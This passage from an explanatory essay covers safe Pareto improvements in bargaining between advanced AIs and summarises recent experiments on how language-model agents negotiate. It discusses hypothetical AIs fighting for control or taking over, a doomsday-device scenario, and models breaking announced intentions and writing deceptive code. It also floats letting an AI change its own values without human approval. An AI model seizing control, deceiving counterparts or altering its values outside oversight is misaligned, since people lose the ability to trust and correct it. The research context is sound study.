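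In their scheme, the parties announce moves in a "token game", for instance by writing them down and revealing them at the same time. The parties have agreed beforehand what each combination of moves will commit them to do, and the moves have no other effect. If the token game has the same structure as the real one, and each outcome is at least as good for both parties as the matching outcome of the real game, playing it is a safe Pareto improvement.

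*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the parties. In its example, each party can stand firm or yield. The second party can also give up everything, leaving the first with 8 and itself with 0. The second party would never choose this by default, because yielding always gives it more.

| Announced moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
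|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First stands firm, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First yields, second stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so in both games standing firm is worthwhile only if the other side has less than a one in six chance of standing firm too. The parties therefore have no reason to change how they play. The payoffs of 5 and 3 arise when the second party gives up everything and the first returns 3. If both stand firm, they use a lottery to decide whether to carry out the original clash, with probability 5/12, or both yield. This gives each an average payoff of −2.

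The gains come from an outcome that the parties would never have reached by themselves, and not every bargaining problem has one. In the 60–40 game described earlier, the two unequal splits already use all 100 units, so the token game must leave them unchanged. Each player's payoffs of 60 and 40 therefore stay the same. A straight-line rescaling that fixes two points changes nothing, so no token game can improve on the original, with or without payments.

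An outsider can get around this obstacle by buying a bet on the result. The two AIs promise to carry out an efficient split whatever they announce, keep only what their announced demands would have given them, and pay the rest to the buyer. The buyer gets 100 if both demand 60, 20 if both demand 40, and otherwise nothing. If each AI demands 60 a third of the time, the bet is worth 1/9 × 100 + 4/9 × 20 = 20. The AIs sell it for 20 and take 10 each, which raises their average payoff from 40 to 50 without changing their incentives to demand 60 or 40.

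The scheme assumes that the AIs make no other commitments before the sale, that the price stays hidden until after play, and that the buyer can't influence the result. The buyer profits when the AIs clash, and in a merger a clash would leave it owning everything the AIs had. When the last two powerful AIs bargain, it is hard to see who could buy the bet or collect on it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that letting parties destroy some of their own payoffs creates improvements in some games where ordinary token games offer none, though in two-player games these improvements can benefit only one player. They tested several methods on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments were especially effective, and payments helped token games far more than they helped the other methods.

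### Programs that renegotiate

AIs that can read each other's code can also use renegotiation programs. Such a program acts as its owner originally intended unless the result would be wasteful and the other side also has a renegotiation program. In that case, each program proposes a result that both sides would prefer, and they adopt it if the proposals match.

In a merger example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over a successor's values by each submitting a program. A's program demands 50% and B's demands 80%. B's program also triggers a doomsday device if the demands are incompatible, as they are here, so both AIs get 0. With renegotiation, the programs make the same demands, but when the demands clash, both AIs try to take over and B doesn't trigger the device. If each AI values that contest at 30, each gets 30 instead of 0. If only one AI adopts a renegotiation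 program, both still get 0.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when each AI would choose such a program for itself. They assume only that each AI chooses the best program given its beliefs about the others, which may be wrong. They prove that each AI does at least as well, by its own estimate, with some renegotiating version of its program as with the original. The result requires the AI to be certain that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate, meaning that any program that fails to reach a renegotiated deal with the new version will treat it exactly as it would have treated the original.

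The programs must still settle on the same improvement. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' proposal, each program announces a set of acceptable results, and the programs then adopt an efficient result from the overlap. Suppose both AIs have demanded 60 in the 60–40 game. A's program accepts any result that gives A at most 60 and B at most 40. B's program accepts any result that gives A at most 40 and B at most 60. The two sets overlap where neither AI gets more than 40, so the AIs settle on 40 each instead of getting nothing. If B's set had also included 60–40, A would have received its full 60.

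DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem guarantees each AI at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 40 in this game. An AI can safely offer this fallback because it gives the rival no more than the rival would have got by conceding. Each program must be able to adjust its set to the program it faces, since a fallback that helps against one rival might replace a better deal with another. The theorem also assumes that rivals won't respond to the fallback by making the AI worse off, and that the programs can read each other perfectly. The researchers prove that even repeated renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum.

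### Three difficulties that remain open

In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain enough to rely on this. One difficulty is choosing among possible improvements. The fallback of 40 each leaves 20 units unused, and the AIs can fight over those 20 as they did over the original 100. More powerful methods can make this harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments tends to make the choice more contentious, because payments can shift gains from one party to the other.

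A fallback can also encourage larger demands. With a fallback of 40 each, demanding 60 brings either 60 or 40, while demanding 40 always brings 40. Both AIs therefore have reason to demand 60 every time, and they each get 40, the same as their average without the fallback. If they had kept demanding 60 only a third of the time, they would have averaged 44.4. The Center suggests that making the fallback offer conditional might solve this problem, but hasn't confirmed it.

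An AI may therefore refuse to take part unless its partner's demands stay the same. The agenda considers two possible tests. Under "participation independence", an AI makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the improvement. Under "foreknowledge independence", its demands also don't depend on whether it expected the partner to take part. The second test is much harder to satisfy, because it covers everything an AI or its developers did beforehand while expecting conflict to do little damage. The Center doesn't yet know which test future AIs would apply.

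Early decisions can also rule out surrogate goals, which may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. An AI that already cares about platinum spheres considers their possible loss when it sets its demands. An AI that sets its demands first and plans to adopt the goal later knows that, by its current values, it will lose nothing if a threat against the spheres is carried out, so its rival has good reason not to cooperate. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident if they prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval and a war leaves no humans to ask. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

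### Cheaper failure or an actual merger

Most of these improvements don't bring about a merger. In the doomsday example, the two AIs still fight for control, and in the token game, both sides still lose if both stand firm. An improvement could in principle replace a failed negotiation with a merger. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two parties that replace a war over territory with a lottery that has the same odds. Two AIs could let such a lottery choose their successor's goals.

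But if Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI know that a breakdown in talks leads to an 80-20 successor, neither will accept less than that fallback gives it. The fallback sets the terms of the merger, and the two AIs have to agree on it beforehand, which involves disputes about weights.

The guaranteed minimum doesn't help these two systems either. When they can divide resources in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each is that the other gets everything, so the guarantee is 0. Both expect more than that from fighting, 40 for Agent-5 and 10 for its rival. The theorem protects AIs only against conflicts that are worse than complete surrender, such as one in which both sides lose things they already value and gain nothing. If AIs could already tolerate a failure to agree, making that failure less harmful would, if anything, give them a reason to hold out for better terms.

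## How today's AI agents bargain

The arguments so far mostly concern bargainers who work out the consequences of every demand and refusal. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how people treat parties they believe to be AIs and how current language models bargain with one another.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied how people bargain with opponents labelled as AI. All 2,234 players were people, recruited online in the United States. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players didn't know which label the others saw on them. Some groups read that the AIs acted independently, and others read that the AIs acted on behalf of a human.

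The players bargained in threes and kept the same partners and labels for ten rounds. In each round they divided 12 points by moving around a grid where each cell stood for one division. To make a deal, at least two players had to stay on the same cell for ten seconds, and a player could break a coalition by moving away before then. The points lost value steadily and were worthless after two minutes.

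In groups that mixed players labelled "AI" with players labelled "human", the "AIs" earned £0.73 per round and the "humans" £0.88, a difference of about 18%. Final agreements included the "AIs" in 83.5% of rounds and the "humans" in 88.2%. Exclusion from agreements accounted for only 29% of the earnings gap, and the rest came from worse terms within them. The difference began with the opening offers, where "human" players facing one opponent of each kind proposed an average of 3.3 points for the other "human" and 2.4 for the "AI".

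All three players were in 58% of the coalitions. In two-player deals, "humans" who faced one "human" and one "AI" partnered with the other "human" 63% of the time. "AIs" who faced one of each partnered with the "human" 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Coalitions between two "humans" broke up before becoming final 13.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for coalitions between two "AIs".

The comparison of break-ups was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered it in advance. The same is true of the findings that the gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were "human" and that it persisted in deals all three accepted. The registered predictions about earnings and first offers held. The data did not clearly support the predictions that players would keep more for themselves in deals with "AIs" or that they would treat AI delegates better than independent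 AIs.

If people treat real AIs this way, an AI that bargains alongside humans may get worse terms than its strength justifies, which would give it a reason to refuse. No AI took part in the experiment, so the results don't show how AIs would respond.

### Bargaining with private values

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which five models bargained over 600 items. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. For 400 of the items, some price was acceptable to both.

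When a deal was possible, the models closed it 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. These rates are consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out only closing every possible deal.

Hard bargaining didn't cause the missed deals. When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, closed 95.6% of the possible deals and took 77% of the surplus in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it missed 13.6% of the possible deals and got only 24% of the surplus in the rest. But o3 could safely open high because it was free to back down later, unlike an agent that had bound itself to its opening price.

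For the other 200 items, no price could benefit both sides, but GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of cases. So a high agreement rate doesn't always mean that the agents bargained well.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated contracts in which only the buyers knew the likely demand for a product. They reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. At the experiment's discount rates, this delay reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34%. AIs that exchange offers in seconds would lose much less. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable group never did.

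When two models bargain over a price, they usually find a deal if there is one. They are worse at finding the best deal when there are several things to trade. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better results. They often offered the other side something it wanted without asking for something they wanted in return, and the opening offers shaped the final terms more than either side's priorities did. Two such agents designing a successor could disclose their goals fully and still settle on a poor combination of them.

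### Majority rule and unanimity

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested group decisions using three copies of the same model. Each copy represented a group and had instructions to get that group as many points as possible. One copy chose a single plan to put to a vote. If the vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests under each voting rule. Each game had two versions, which differed in the messages the proposer saw, so there were 24 votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 plans passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Every game contained a compromise that would have benefited all three groups, so the models failed to agree on one in 22 of the 24 unanimity votes.

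Another experiment points to the proposer as the cause of the failures, although these results might suggest that vetoes are to blame. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, played 60 games under a unanimity rule. Before each vote, the group that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly ask for a different one. One game had these payoffs.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Group making the request | Third group |
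|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the second group requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer lost 16 points by trying for 77 instead of offering the compromise that would have given its own group 57.

In all 60 games, the group at risk asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote only 6 times. In another 60 games, where the proposer also saw a count of how many groups each plan would benefit, it did so 31 times. That is no better than chance, because two of the four plans benefited everyone. The voters approved all 37 of these plans, and the group that would have lost points vetoed each of the other 83.

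No voter in these games held out by rejecting a plan that was better for its group than the fallback. They had no reason to, because each vote was final and a refusal couldn't bring a better offer. Theorists predict waste under unanimity because parties demand too much on purpose, whereas these proposers demanded too much because they failed to consider how others would vote. More capable models should make this mistake less often, but they would still have an incentive to hold out in longer negotiations. Ali tested the effect of the counts on only one model, and not with private information or with different models in one group.

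Language models may also bargain less aggressively than systems built to maximise a payoff. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Manning and colleagues (2025) had 216 people, several language models and custom statistical agents play the same multi-player trading games. The language models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted. People made proposals that fitted norms of fairness and were refused more often, but they earned about as much as the language models. The statistical agents earned the most, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals.

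### Contracts, promises and readable code

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partially tests whether enforcement or bargaining is the main obstacle to cooperation. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all would do better if everyone cooperated. The researchers then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. Under the contract arrangement, each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did, the agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if they accepted it. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

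| Arrangement | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with access to their past choices | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

In theory, several of these arrangements can support full cooperation, so the large differences come from how the models used them. The results favour Dai's view that cooperation becomes much easier once agreements are enforceable. But in most of these games the players are in identical positions and one joint outcome is clearly best, so there is little to dispute. The trust game, in which the two players have different roles, was harder. For every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, only half to two thirds of the proposed contracts made cooperation a stable choice. In the public goods game, 94% of contracts across all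 the models did. A merger between unequal AIs would be more like the trust game.

Agents' promises are much less dependable when nothing enforces them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models write a private plan, announce an intention and then act, over ten rounds in each of six games. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as just talk, and this difference gave some models higher payoffs throughout the game.

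Instead of relying on announcements, agents could read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

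Models were less accurate with strategies that involve chance. This matters for DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating program, which must sometimes cooperate at random. A 12% error rate would also be dangerous if one misreading could start a war.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play for them. Each agent could study its opponent's last program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code, but did not do much better than their opponents. Reading a program shows how it will play the current game, but not what the agent that wrote it will do afterwards, because the agent's own neural network is not readable.

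### Tests of rash commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to test whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent them from using safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) later. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first of these tests but gives no figures. The summary of DiGiovanni's guide in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) covers the workflow, the next steps and what should count as a clear failure, but gives no results. The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, but they describe this as anecdotal.

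The nearest evidence comes from the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent that judged Claude's reliability by its conduct when little was at stake would have been badly wrong later. The models couldn't bind themselves irrevocably, so the game tested how they use threats rather than whether they would enter a commitment race.

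### Goals that come from a prompt

The agents in these experiments got their goals from their instructions. The results are therefore useful for predicting what a given model will do in a similar task, such as buying supplies for a company, but less useful for predicting whether an AI with lasting goals of its own would give up its resources.

In bargaining theory, a more patient party gets a larger share, and an AI with long-term goals would presumably be very patient. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* set each agent's patience in its prompt, and that setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was split. The split also varied with the company that made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's.

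Training also changes how willing models are to hold out. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error, with rewards based on results, increased the number of deals again but reduced the models' share. Current language models may therefore become less generous if developers train them to win negotiations.

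Laboratory experiments with people, such as those on how often landowners hold out, are weak evidence of how AIs would bargain. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with earlier results from human players. Only one matched people's average offer in the ultimatum game, which is 40% of the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model either cooperated far more often than people typically do or never cooperated.

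The agents in these experiments also had less at stake than AIs deciding whether to merge. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real belongings of Anthropic's employees and the more capable agents got better prices. An agent that made a bad trade lost nothing of its own. The experiments can reveal errors in an agent's reasoning, such as accepting a loss or ignoring how others will vote, but they can't test whether an AI would risk a war to get a larger say in a permanent successor, because none of the agents had anything permanent to lose.
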